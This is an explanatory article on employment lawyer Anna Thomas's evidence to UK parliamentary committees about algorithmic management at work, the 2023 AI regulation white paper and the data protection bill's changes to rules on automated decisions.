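# Anna Thomas's evidence to Parliament on AI at work, AI regulation and data protection reform

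## Who Anna Thomas is, what evidence she gave, and the law it addressed

Anna Thomas is a former employment barrister who co-founded and directs the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), an independent British organisation that studies how new technology changes jobs. Since 2022 she has argued before UK parliamentary committees that employers who use artificial intelligence (AI) to hire, manage or dismiss people should owe them certain legal duties, whatever the industry or regulator. She addressed two government proposals from March 2023 in particular. The white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" left existing regulators to govern AI, and the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (the 2023 Bill) would have relaxed the limits on decisions that computers make about people.

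Thomas practised at Devereux Chambers. According to the APPG on the Future of Work's *APPG Speaker Briefing* (2023), she also acted as counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and ran policy for the Future of Work Commission before she set up IFOW. Her evidence reflects her legal training and is far more about duties, thresholds and remedies than forecasts of job losses.

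IFOW is also the research partner of the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on the future of work, and in July 2026 the MP Justin Madders stated for the record that it clerks the group as well. This is not unusual, but it affects how much weight to give the group's 2021 report, which recommended a proposed law that IFOW had published the year before.

### The hearings

On 17 October 2022 Thomas spoke to a different group, the APPG on AI, in a House of Lords committee room. MPs and peers form APPGs around a shared interest, and outside organisations often run and fund them. The groups have no formal powers and ministers don't have to reply to them, so evidence to an APPG is best thought of as a briefing to parliamentarians who are already interested. Big Innovation Centre's *Precarious Work & The Digital Economy* (2022), the published account of the meeting, names the Centre as secretariat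 and lists Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PwC among the group's supporters. Thomas told the group that an employer could combine headsets, heat sensors, wearable devices and CCTV to predict how a person is likely to work in future. She was describing what the technology allows, and gave no figure for how many workplaces do this.

Four weeks later, on 15 November 2022, she appeared before the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee, a select committee. Select committees are permanent cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government departments. They choose their own inquiries, invite written submissions, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations, which the government is expected to answer but need not accept. The transcript, the BEIS Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2022), shows that Thomas sat on a panel with the GMB trade union, a recruiters'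 trade body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. She reported on IFOW's review of the tools that firms use to audit hiring software. It found that few of the tools stated the purpose of the audit or defined fairness, some carried over assumptions from the United States, and they generally could not correct the faults they found. Mark Pawsey, a Conservative MP, then challenged her for calling low-paid jobs "vulnerable" to automation, arguing that automation might improve them. She conceded that it might, but said that "at the moment we are not seeing that happening".

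That sentence appears in the committee's April 2023 report, UK Parliament's *Post-pandemic economic growth*, whose appendix also lists a written submission from IFOW (ULM0082). Select committees can test the evidence they hear. When the legal campaign group Foxglove and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism disputed Amazon's evidence to the same inquiry, the MPs wrote to the company about the discrepancies. Select committee evidence therefore carries more weight than a talk to an APPG, but it does not make a witness responsible for the committee's recommendations. IFOW's *BEIS Committee Report*, published on its website, says that the committee "affirmed" its evidence, but the passage it quotes in support is a general one about the economic promise of automation. The committee's call for impact assessments and a right to consultation matches IFOW's evidence more closely. However, the GMB's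 Laurence Turner had backed a statutory right to consultation on the same panel, and the inquiry published more than a hundred written submissions, so it is unclear how much Thomas influenced the result.

The 2023 Bill began with a government consultation, in which a department publishes its proposals and anyone may reply. Consultation lets people comment early, often before there is a draft law, but the replies go to the department that wrote the proposals, and one reply counts for little among many. Neil Ross of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, put the number of responses to this consultation at about 3,000. According to the TUC (2023), the federation of British trade unions, it answered the consultation, "Data: A New Direction", in November 2021; ministers responded in June 2022, introduced a first Bill on 18 July and introduced a second version on 8 March 2023. The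 TUC dates the first Bill's withdrawal to 5 September 2022, when MPs were due to debate it, but the BEIS Committee's report dates it to March 2023. The later date fits better with the November hearing, where Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute still spoke of that Bill as "on the table".

Thomas gave evidence on the second version of the bill on 10 May 2023, to a public bill committee, which the House of Commons sets up to examine a single bill. Its members may hear witnesses before they go through the text clause by clause and vote on amendments. The committee heard 23 people that day, and its timetable gave Thomas, Jeni Tennison of the campaign Connected by Data and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute about 35 minutes between them. It was due to start going through the bill line by line six days later. A public bill committee doesn't write a report weighing the evidence,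 so a witness's point changes the bill only if a member turns it into an amendment and a majority votes for it.

Her most recent appearance was on 8 July 2026, before another select committee, the Business and Trade Committee. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) lists her alongside the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs London's taskforce on AI and jobs, and Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC. It was the inquiry's last hearing, and three ministers gave evidence later that afternoon. In between, an agenda for 15 November 2023 lists Thomas as opening a session of the APPG on the future of work, which her institute supports.

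Apart from ULM0082, a search found no written submission from Thomas or IFOW to the Public Bill Committee, the 2026 inquiry or the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI, though one may exist.

Both 2022 sessions came before the white paper, so anything Thomas said in them about the government's approach to AI refers to an earlier policy statement from summer 2022. Her evidence could address the white paper itself only from May 2023.

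### Algorithmic management and the law before reform

Much of this evidence concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work, such as choosing recruits, drawing up shifts, setting targets, monitoring and disciplining. Cantwell-Corn told the Business and Trade Committee to distinguish it from the automation of tasks, because the software takes over the relationship between employer and employee. In Amazon warehouses, for example, the company's systems monitor each worker's productivity and flag poor performance. Brian Palmer, who spoke for Amazon, accepted before the BEIS Committee that three productivity flags could get an employee fired, though Amazon later wrote that his answer was not fully correct. The MPs concluded that the algorithms helped to identify performance problems but did not make the decision themselves.

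The old law's protection depended on whether a human took the decision. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision had legal effects for them or affected them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal would ordinarily have such an effect, and in Kind's view so would recruitment by algorithm.

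An employer could still leave such a decision to a computer if this was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if domestic law authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person had given explicit consent. Consent is a poor basis at work because an applicant who refuses may not get the job, so most employers had to argue that automation was necessary to the contract. An employer who relied on contract or consent had to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or trade union membership, required suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

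Critics and supporters of Article 22 described it similarly. Bojana Bellamy, who leads the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, told the Public Bill Committee that it amounted to a prohibition subject to "consent or contract", and that this was unrealistic as AI spreads. Birtwistle, who worried about losing it, also called it a sort of prohibition with exceptions.

The word "solely" limited the protection Article 22 gave workers. If a warehouse manager considers the software's flags and then dismisses someone, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, however heavily the manager relied on the software. Article 22 can still apply if the manager merely signs off whatever the system proposes, because human involvement has to be real to count. But an employee will rarely be able to tell which happened.

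Article 35 separately required a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that was likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The cases in which an assessment was always compulsory included large-scale use of special category data. They also included systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that led to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which closely fits algorithmic management. The employer had to describe the processing, show that it was necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and say how it would reduce them. It had to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", and it had no general duty to publish the result. Thomas pointed out to the APPG on AI that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had just issued draft guidance on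 monitoring at work that recommended an assessment even where the law did not require one.

### The three earlier reports

Thomas named three pieces of work when she introduced her case to the Public Bill Committee. The oldest is *Mind the Gap* (2020), the final report of IFOW's Equality Task Force. *Mind the Gap* analysed in detail how existing law falls short when algorithms shape decisions about work, and was the first to propose an Accountability for Algorithms Act. Thomas summarised IFOW's analysis for the BEIS Committee, saying that there are gaps between the UK GDPR and equality law.

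She is a named author of the second, *The Amazonian Era* (2021), written with her IFOW colleague Abigail Gilbert. She told the APPG on AI that it found the tools, practices and business models of the gig economy spreading through traditional sectors, with profound effects on who gets work and how good the work is. The report helped prompt an inquiry that the APPG on the Future of Work ran from May to July 2021. The inquiry's report, *The New Frontier* (2021), appeared that November under a Conservative MP, David Davis, a Labour MP, Clive Lewis, and a Labour peer, Lord Knight. It contains the fullest statement of the programme that Thomas later took to the committees.

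The parliamentarians found that constant monitoring and automated target-setting were associated with marked harm to workers' mental and physical wellbeing, and that people seldom knew how employers used their data or how to challenge the result. James Bloodworth, a journalist, said he was given productivity targets that supposedly reflected his colleagues' speed. He and the others could not check whether anyone was meeting the targets, and were told they could lose their jobs if they missed them. The group placed the problem "between data protection, labour and equality laws", and its main remedy was the Act that IFOW had proposed.

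At the centre of that Act was a duty on companies and public bodies to carry out, disclose and act on an algorithmic impact assessment wherever a system had significant effects on work or workers, including on access to a job and its terms. The assessment had four parts:

1. Identify who might be affected, before buying or deploying the system, and treat workers as key stakeholders throughout.
2. Analyse the risks, with IFOW's Good Work Charter as a checklist. The charter's ten headings are access, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning.
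3. Change the design, or take other suitable action, in response.
4. Go on assessing and responding for as long as the system is in use.

An equality impact assessment and some independent evaluation were compulsory elements. The statute would fix the aims and leave the methods to guidance.

The group attached new rights to the duty. Workers would be entitled to a full explanation of a system's purpose, outcomes and significant impacts, and to "involvement", a stronger form of consultation, in its design and use. Developers had objected that full explanations would expose their intellectual property and help workers game the system. In response, the group proposed a layered explanation, with the more sensitive material going only to regulators. Unions and specialist charities could exercise these rights for individuals who agreed, and unions would have their own right to consultation over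 high-risk tools. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the digital regulators coordinate, would gain power to suspend systems and issue statutory guidance across sectors. The group also wanted the principles of good work to guide the government's AI Strategy, and asked the Cabinet Office to start a separate "Work 5.0" strategy on automation.

The group overstated some of its supporting case when it wrote that corporations were not required to produce "any assessment" of how their algorithmic systems affect their workforce. Article 35 already required one for high-risk uses of personal data, and the rights and freedoms it protects go beyond privacy. The law lacked a requirement to assess the job itself, including its pace, pay and the discretion left to the worker, and to let workers read the assessment.

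The experts' views on equality law were closer than they sound. Helen Mountfield QC told the APPG's inquiry that the Equality Act generally places no duty on employers or software designers to consider discrimination in advance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the BEIS Committee that the Act was sufficient wherever discrimination can be identified, but that workers may be unable to identify it. If the Commission is right, the case for a new duty is mainly that workers need information from employers, and much less that they lack rights to sue them.

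The group's survey evidence is useful but limited. In a poll for the TUC, 31% of workers agreed that their workplace consults staff before introducing new technology, which is good evidence that consultation is uncommon. In IFOW's own survey of members of Usdaw, the shopworkers' union, 49% thought more consultation would produce better-designed and more effective systems. That is a large minority, but the survey measured what members expected rather than what happened where employers did consult.

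## Why she said the white paper would leave gaps at work

The government did not adopt the Act that IFOW had proposed. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper of 29 March 2023, ministers put no new obligation on employers. They set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them in the areas they already covered:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably, and someone should keep checking for risks for as long as they are in use.
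- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
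- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to require regulators to have due regard to them. A regulator with such a duty must show that it considered the principles, but it can decide that a principle requires no action in its sector and still comply. Ministers also said they would not introduce the duty if the voluntary version worked well enough. A team inside government would monitor risks across the economy and help regulators coordinate, and there would be no new AI regulator.

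The government waited mainly because the technology was changing quickly. It thought that fixed rules could hold back innovation and would be hard to revise, and it wanted more evidence before it legislated. It also argued that risk depends on use. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less control than a similar one in medical diagnosis, and the regulator in each field knows that field best. The government thought a single AI regulator would cause confusion by cutting across the others. Ministers worried about small firms too, since most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and can't easily afford to work through overlapping rules.

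The argument from expertise works well for medicines or banking, where one regulator knows the field well, but is much weaker for employment, where several bodies share the job. The white paper gives the example of an imaginary company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms and may disadvantage groups that employers have rarely chosen in the past. The government would encourage the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate to write joint guidance, which could recommend impact assessments, checks for bias and a route for complaints. The inspectorate supervises recruitment agencies, so an employer that bought the same software for its own personnel department would mostly fall outside its remit. A rejected candidate would gain no new enforceable rights,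 because the approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress" at this stage.

Ministers called the existing law a "complex patchwork of legal requirements", accepted that some risks fall between regulators, and noted that some regulators had little expertise in AI. They proposed to look for gaps through monitoring and then fill them one at a time, by changing a regulator's remit or, if necessary, the law. So they disagreed with Thomas mostly about whether it was necessary to wait for the monitoring before filling gaps.

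### The legal-gap argument

Thomas had argued against leaving AI at work to individual regulators four months before the white paper, at the BEIS Committee hearing of 15 November 2022. She was discussing the July 2022 policy paper, an earlier version of the same idea with six principles. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute had just told MPs that Britain has more than 100 regulators, that some of their remits overlap while others leave big gaps, and that workers would be among the first to feel some of those gaps. Each regulator could also develop its own interpretation of fairness. Thomas agreed strongly, and her own argument went like this:

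1. Data protection law is one way to think about rights at work, but those rights are "not all about privacy", and data protection gives only a limited view of the rest.
2. Workers are more than data subjects, the legal term for the people whom personal data describes.
3. AI also affects future employees, who are not yet data subjects at all.
4. Equality law does not cover everything that data protection leaves out. IFOW had compared the two and found gaps between them.
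5. Regulators working sector by sector therefore cannot deal with AI at work alone, although clearer remits would help. An overarching framework for accountability is needed, and it should operate before harm occurs.

She gave this short answer in the last minutes of the session without examples, but the same panel had already supplied some. Thomas had pointed out that discrimination law protects a list of historically disadvantaged groups, whereas AI can sort people by far more traits. Suppose a tool learns that applicants who fill in the form late at night tend to leave the job sooner, and ranks them lower. Unless the habit correlates with sex, disability, race or another protected characteristic, those applicants have no discrimination claim. Data protection law requires employers to process personal data fairly, which might cover the case, but the applicants would first have to discover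 what the tool had done.

Kind's example was software that supposedly reads a candidate's reliability from facial movements. The law gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify people, and this software uses it to classify them. Laurence Turner of the GMB raised blacklisting, which keeps union activists out of work. The 2010 regulations against it depend on there being a list. The last big blacklist, in the construction industry, was kept on index cards, and Turner doubted that the regulations would cover a model that predicted who was likely to cause trouble.

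Blacklisting is Thomas's strongest example. If the regulations don't cover a predictive model, the model will be lawful under them however well regulators coordinate. Better coordination helps when two regulators disagree or each assumes the other is responsible, but not when Parliament hasn't given any regulator the necessary rule.

Her point about future employees doesn't apply to ordinary job applicants, who become data subjects with data protection rights as soon as the employer or its software holds their details. It does apply to someone who joins a warehouse next year and has to meet targets that software derived from data on this year's staff. Nobody held data about that person when the employer chose the system and set the pace, so they had no rights to exercise at the time, though a data protection impact assessment might have considered people like them.

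The gaps also don't prove that Britain needs an overarching framework. Parliament could rewrite the blacklisting regulations, extend the protection of biometric data and leave everything else alone, which is roughly what the white paper envisaged. The best reason to prefer a general duty is that employment spans every sector. Banks, hospitals and warehouses all hire and monitor people, but the bodies that regulate banks and hospitals exist mainly to protect customers and patients. A sectoral approach will therefore tend to miss the relationship between employer and worker. Thomas didn't spell this out to the MPs, but her conclusion depends on it.

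### What IFOW asked of the regulators

IFOW also made a more modest proposal, to improve how regulators work together. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority, none of which is chiefly concerned with employment. In its *Response to the Digital Regulation Consultation Forum consultation on algorithmic auditing* (2022; the title misnames the forum), IFOW asked the DRCF to admit the Health and Safety Executive and the single enforcement body for employment rights that the government was then planning, or at least to work closely with them. It also wanted the regulators to sign one common set of guidance, with minimum "red lines" in an Act of Parliament.

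IFOW went further in the same document and asked the regulators to treat work as high-risk in itself. Any system that might affect access to work, or its terms, conditions or quality, would need an external audit, with no further test of its risk. IFOW's reasons were that individual rights at work matter a great deal and that employers know far more about these systems than workers do. By contrast, the government said in the white paper that it would not assign risk levels to whole sectors.

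The government's argument is stronger here. Almost any software that managers use might affect the quality of someone's work, and an external audit of a simple rota app would be hard to justify. Even witnesses sympathetic to Thomas wanted finer distinctions. Kind told the BEIS Committee that some systems might need only transparency and others consultation, and Turner said that a routine software update probably shouldn't trigger a right to be consulted.

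IFOW responded to the white paper within a week in *IFOW Newsletter April 2023* (2023), an institutional document signed "Anna and the IFOW team". It argued that the government would succeed only if it built up the capacity, resources and powers of the regulators and the DRCF. It also said that effects on good work had to be given prominence "rather than ignored", and that the government's planned pilots should include in-depth impact assessments and shared governance at work. The tone was friendly, and the newsletter did not call for a new law. Thomas had been more demanding in September 2021, when she called for "an overarching, principles-led regime" in *IFOW responds to UK Government AI Strategy* (2021). Eighteen months later, ministers had produced the principles but no regime to enforce them.

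IFOW also used the newsletter to launch its Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which it hoped regulators would adopt. IFOW discloses in *Good Work recognised as a means for advancing responsible AI* that the Information Commissioner's Office paid for the employers' version and a TUC working group commissioned one for union representatives. IFOW therefore had some interest in a policy that would increase demand for impact assessments, although it had recommended them since 2020, well before it had a toolkit to offer.

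Thomas mentioned the white paper in person before the Public Bill Committee on 10 May 2023. Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2023), records her saying that employment law helps in some areas, such as unfair dismissal and consultation over redundancies, but that "it is a patchwork, and it is not clear". Ministers had also called the law on AI generally a patchwork. She wanted businesses to have clarity and people at work to have reassurance that the white paper's principles would ultimately apply to their data. She was therefore accepting the principles and asking for them to bind employers. Her examples support her, since unfair dismissal law can't help job applicants turned down by software, who haven't been dismissed.

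The public consultation on the white paper closed on 21 June 2023. The government lists IFOW among those who replied through the online survey, but IFOW does not seem to have published its answers. *IFOW Newsletter June 2023* (2023), again signed by Thomas and her team, called for "appropriate workplace protections and obligations". It also said IFOW had spent recent weeks drafting principles on digital information at work with Labour's shadow culture and digital team. By then, IFOW was helping the opposition write an alternative as well as advising the government on its own plan.

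### Can audits of hiring software fill the gap?

The white paper relied partly on "tools for trustworthy AI", such as technical standards and audits, to do what legislation might otherwise do. The weak hiring audits Thomas had described to the BEIS Committee are therefore a problem for the government's plan. Employers can use AI to decide who sees a job advert, to screen applicants through games and personality tests, and to run background checks that may include social media. Audits are supposed to check whether these uses treat people unfairly, but few of the tools in IFOW's review defined fairness.

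Thomas didn't say which American assumptions the tools carried over, but the four-fifths rule is a likely one. American agencies treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Britain's Equality Act has no such threshold, so an employer could still face a claim in Britain over a tool that passes under the American rule.

Her complaint that the tools could not correct the faults they found is less damaging, since a financial auditor doesn't rewrite a company's accounts either. The bigger problem is that the law didn't require anyone to act on an audit's findings, which would be true however good the tool was. Thomas didn't tell MPs how many tools IFOW had examined or how it chose them, and the market has had four years to improve since then. Her evidence is a fair reason to doubt that voluntary audits could be relied on much in 2022,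 but it is limited evidence about the tools employers can buy today.

### Does involving workers improve results?

Thomas has also argued that employers do better when they involve their staff in introducing AI. If she is right, a duty to involve workers costs businesses less than it appears to, and the government has much less reason to worry about burdening them.

She has become more confident about this over time. In November 2022 she told MPs that "initial results" suggested that sharing information and working in partnership were likely to lead to better outcomes. In July 2026 she told the Business and Trade Committee that research in several disciplines shows that "involvement mediates better results". Both times she drew on her own institute's work, the Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing. The Nuffield Foundation supports this research programme, which is named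 after the economist Sir Christopher Pissarides, who co-founded IFOW with her.

The main evidence from the Review is a survey of British firms, which Thomas thought covered 2,000 of them. She said the survey showed that high-involvement management, in which staff have a real say in how the work is done, was an important and neglected factor. The government summarised IFOW's 2023 report on firms' adoption of AI and robotics in its reply to the consultation. According to that summary, adopting these technologies had a positive net effect on skills and job creation on average, and the good effects on jobs and their quality were associated with how ready the firm was. Neither Thomas nor the government gave the size of the association or said how the survey measured readiness and involvement.

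Thomas probably used "mediates" to mean that AI turns out better in firms that involve their workers. The word has a stronger meaning in statistics, where a mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. AI would have to lead managers to involve their staff, and that involvement would then have to improve the results. A survey can show that involvement and better results go together, but not, on its own, that involvement was responsible, because well-run firms may consult their staff and also do well for other reasons.

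Two of her fellow witnesses in 2026 gave reasons to take that possibility seriously. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC said that the best uses of AI are found in organisations that are generally managed fairly and effectively, and Baroness Lane-Fox thought that it depended entirely on good management and leadership. If so, a law that made badly run firms consult staff might produce meetings but not the benefits. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow firms before and after they began to involve staff, or compare similar firms where something other than management quality determined which ones consulted.

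IFOW carried out eight case studies with the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, for Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. They cover responsible adoption of AI in several types of organisation, including small firms and the public sector. Thomas said there were pockets of good practice, but in "no one case" had an employer involved workers systematically at every level, from the choice of tools to the design of jobs and careers. The studies can show that involving workers is practicable, but not that full involvement works better, since none of the eight employers tried it. Dan Aldridge MP had asked for specific examples, but Thomas named none of the organisations and referred the committee to the published studies.

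Some support comes from outside IFOW. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told the same committee that during the computer revolution the most productive firms tended to be decentralised, with junior staff able to take decisions. He explained that a new technology requires experiment, and that the people who use it are best placed to find out what it is good for. Turner had given MPs an example of the opposite in 2022. A utilities company gave its engineers a system that planned their driving, and they found its instructions perverse. The company threatened to discipline those who ignored them, so the engineers followed them to the letter and seriously damaged a vehicle. But Frey's evidence is again an association, and it concerns the power to decide, which goes well beyond a right to be consulted.

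Speaking directly after Thomas in 2022, Kind raised the more basic caution that research was inconclusive about whether AI raised productivity at all. She recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark from the 1980s that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This is compatible with Thomas's view. In *IFOW Newsletter July 2023* (2023), IFOW reported that automation raises productivity only when other factors are in place to support it. If most firms lack those factors, the average gain will be small. But Kind's point does mean that in 2022 nobody had measured a dependable gain that involvement could increase. In July 2026 Cantwell-Corn told MPs that firms had adopted AI widely but shallowly, and that it still did not show up in the statistics.

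Involving workers plausibly improves results, and there is a sensible explanation for why it would. But the evidence Thomas gave Parliament isn't strong enough for anyone to promise employers that a legal duty would pay for itself, so the case for one has to rest mainly on fairness to workers.

### Unions, business and the government's reply

The TUC was much harsher about the white paper than IFOW. Its press release, *TUC criticises “flimsy” and “vague” Artificial Intelligence (AI) white paper*, accused ministers of passing the buck and of offering regulators no clear guidance. The TUC's *Consultation response to AI White Paper* (2023) took the standpoint of workers and stressed collective bargaining, regulation and enforcement. The TUC wanted legislation specifically about employment. Thomas spoke at its AI summit that April, as did a representative of techUK. Her aims overlapped with the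 TUC's, but she hoped to build on the white paper's principles.

The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' organisation, supported the government's general direction. Its *Why the business voice needs to be heard on AI regulation* described its recommendations as a way to keep the approach proportionate, coordinated and able to build trust. They included working with the United States and the EU and updating British rules as international ones developed. Business and unions both complained about incoherence, but the CBI was concerned about companies that face several sets of rules, while the TUC was concerned about workers whom none of them protects. The DRCF (2023) welcomed the emphasis on coordination between regulators. *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023), by academics at Bristol, disputed that the five principles improved on the existing patchwork.

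Ministers responded in February, in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), after receiving 409 written responses. Over half of respondents agreed that the principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively, which supports the government's position. But most also said that the existing ways to seek redress for harm from AI were inadequate, because the harm is hard to detect and litigation is expensive. Most supported a legal duty on regulators, and around a third wanted further targeted legislation. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, so these proportions show only that Thomas's concerns were common among those who responded.

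The government accepted that AI at work could create or amplify risks such as surveillance and discrimination in recruitment, and said that growth must not come at the expense of employment rights. It said Britain already had robust employment protections and specialist tribunals, and promised updated guidance on AI in recruitment and human resources for spring 2024. This doesn't answer Thomas's argument that some rights are missing, because a tribunal can only enforce rights that exist. She also said that workers often can't tell when something has gone wrong, in which case they wouldn't know to bring a claim.

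The UK government moved towards IFOW's position on regulators. It announced £10 million to improve their expertise, set up a steering committee to coordinate them and promised to review gaps in their powers, but it left the duty on regulators for later. It was seriously considering binding rules only for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, and these would not affect an employer that buys a shortlisting tool. The technology department also asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It wrote to the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but not to the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which the white paper had named in its recruitment example.

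The TUC's general secretary, Paul Nowak, responded the same day in *Government is still “ducking the issue” of regulating AI at work* (2024). He repeated the demand for employment-specific legislation and said that a minimalist approach would leave many people at risk of exploitation and discrimination.

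## What she told MPs about automated decisions, and the duties she proposed

The white paper left existing law as it was, but the 2023 Bill, already before Parliament, would have changed it. Clause 11 would have replaced Article 22, which let computers make important decisions about people only in a few cases, with new Articles 22A to 22D.

The UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* puts the definitions in Article 22A. In the version that ministers carried into the next session, with clause 11 renumbered as clause 12, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, a test kept from Article 22. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal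 data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work.

Article 22B still restricted automated decisions, but mainly those that use special category data. An employer could automate such a decision if the person had given explicit consent to all the processing behind it. Without that consent, the employer needed a substantial public interest and had to show that the decision was necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

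Employers could automate most other significant decisions if they had an ordinary legal basis for using the data and followed the safeguards in Article 22C. They would have to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 already provided most of these safeguards, so the main change was to when employers could automate decisions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Public Bill Committee that the Bill brought in "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation use data for its own purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, suggested that this let companies do whatever they wanted. Birtwistle replied that they would still have to pass the balancing test. He was right, but passing it is easier than showing that a contract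 makes automation necessary.

Article 22D let ministers decide by regulation whether human involvement in a particular kind of case was meaningful, and which effects were significant. A minister could therefore have ruled that a supervisor's quick check was enough to exempt a dismissal from the safeguards. Birtwistle wanted the data protection regulator to interpret these terms instead.

Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) records the SNP's Carol Monaghan objecting to the government's explanatory notes, which suggested that an organisation might notify people of an automated decision after taking it. A worker might then learn about the software only when dismissed.

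Other clauses relaxed what an employer had to do before using a system. They replaced the data protection impact assessment with a simpler "assessment of high risk processing" and removed the duty to seek, where appropriate, the views of affected people or their representatives. That duty was weak, but it gave unions some basis for asking to be involved. The Bill also let organisations refuse requests for personal data that were "vexatious or excessive". Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data told the committee that most of the Bill's savings for business came from this change. She thought companies would get fewer requests if they published their risk assessments.

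### The case for the Bill

John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, supported the reform. In his office's *Information Commissioner’s Response to the Data Protection and Digital Information (No 2)* (2023), he wrote that the office had opposed an early proposal to abolish the right to human review and was pleased that ministers had kept that right. He thought the new rules on automated decisions would be simpler to apply, and he agreed with concentrating compulsory paperwork on high-risk processing, though he wanted the law to define "high risk" more clearly. His office had advised on the drafting and stood to gain enforcement powers, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he had criticised earlier proposals that threatened the office's independence, and ministers had changed them.

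In its written evidence, *Data Protection and Digital Information No. 2 Bill* (2023), the trade association techUK argued that the reform would separate low-risk automated decisions, such as personalising an online service, from those that can seriously affect someone's life. It put technologies that help with hiring and employment in the second group. However, Article 22 already excluded trivial decisions, so Parliament didn't need clause 11 to exempt them.

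techUK's argument about small firms is better. Under the Bill, a hairdresser that processed little personal data would not have to keep the records or carry out the risk assessments expected of a global company. Neil Ross of techUK also told MPs that more flexible rules would let trade unions propose their own ideal standards for how a company handles data. They could do so, but the employer would not have to respond.

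There is also an argument for clause 11 itself, which would have let employers automate decisions openly and offer a review afterwards. Under the old law, an employer with a good reason to automate a decision often had to stretch an exception or add a manager to the process mainly for appearances. The change is reasonable if reviews catch the mistakes that matter, but Thomas thought that at work they often would not.

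### What Thomas told the committee

Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)* (2023) records that Labour's Stephanie Peacock asked Thomas whether the current law on automated decisions did enough to protect workers, and that Thomas said no. She called the Bill's aim of simplifying the law "very good", but said that it weakened the law on human involvement, assessing risks in advance, consultation and access to relevant information, which were all especially important at work.

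Peacock then asked whether safeguards such as the right to human review would be enough. Thomas replied, "Not in themselves". She said technology was changing the terms, quality and organisation of work as well as who got it, so the safeguards should be "moving in the other direction". Defeating clause 11 would not have satisfied her, because she was asking for more than the old Article 22.

Thomas gave three examples from IFOW's research. Employers told people what rate they had to reach to keep their jobs, but not which factors went into it. Systems often ignored the time staff spent with customers, because an algorithm could not easily capture and score it. Older workers felt "designed out" by the systems employers were using. Thomas didn't say how common these problems were.

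They do show why a right to contest a decision may not help much. Workers who don't know what counts towards a target can't explain what is wrong with it. If a shop assistant falls behind because she helps customers, the system may have measured her speed correctly, so a manager who checks the figures will find no error. An older worker may suspect that the targets favour younger colleagues, but can't confirm it without seeing their results.

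Thomas's main argument was that if only individuals have rights, and not groups, it may be impossible to know about a system's effects or respond to them. Edwards had partly conceded this earlier that morning, when he said that organisations know so much more than citizens that the law should not rely on citizens alone to uphold standards. He concluded that a strong regulator should act on citizens' behalf. Thomas wanted employers to look for problems themselves, before the regulator had anything to investigate.

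Birtwistle proposed the smaller change of extending Article 22B's stricter rules to any decision involving high-risk processing. An employer would then have needed meaningful human involvement, explicit consent or a substantial public interest. This would have restored much of the old restriction, but it would not have required anyone to compare a system's effects on different groups. Tennison wanted to give rights to "decision subjects", meaning everyone a decision affects, even if the organisation holds no data about them. MPs debated a similar definition six days later (Hansard, 2023). It would have given more people rights, but each of them would still have had to find out that something was wrong.

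### The duties she proposed

Thomas explained the duties she proposed in answers to several MPs. Monaghan was worried that people would ignore notices about automated decisions, as they ignore notices about website cookies. Thomas replied that the duties would always apply if a decision affected access to work, termination, pay, contractual status or contractual terms. For other decisions, they would apply only if the impact was significant.

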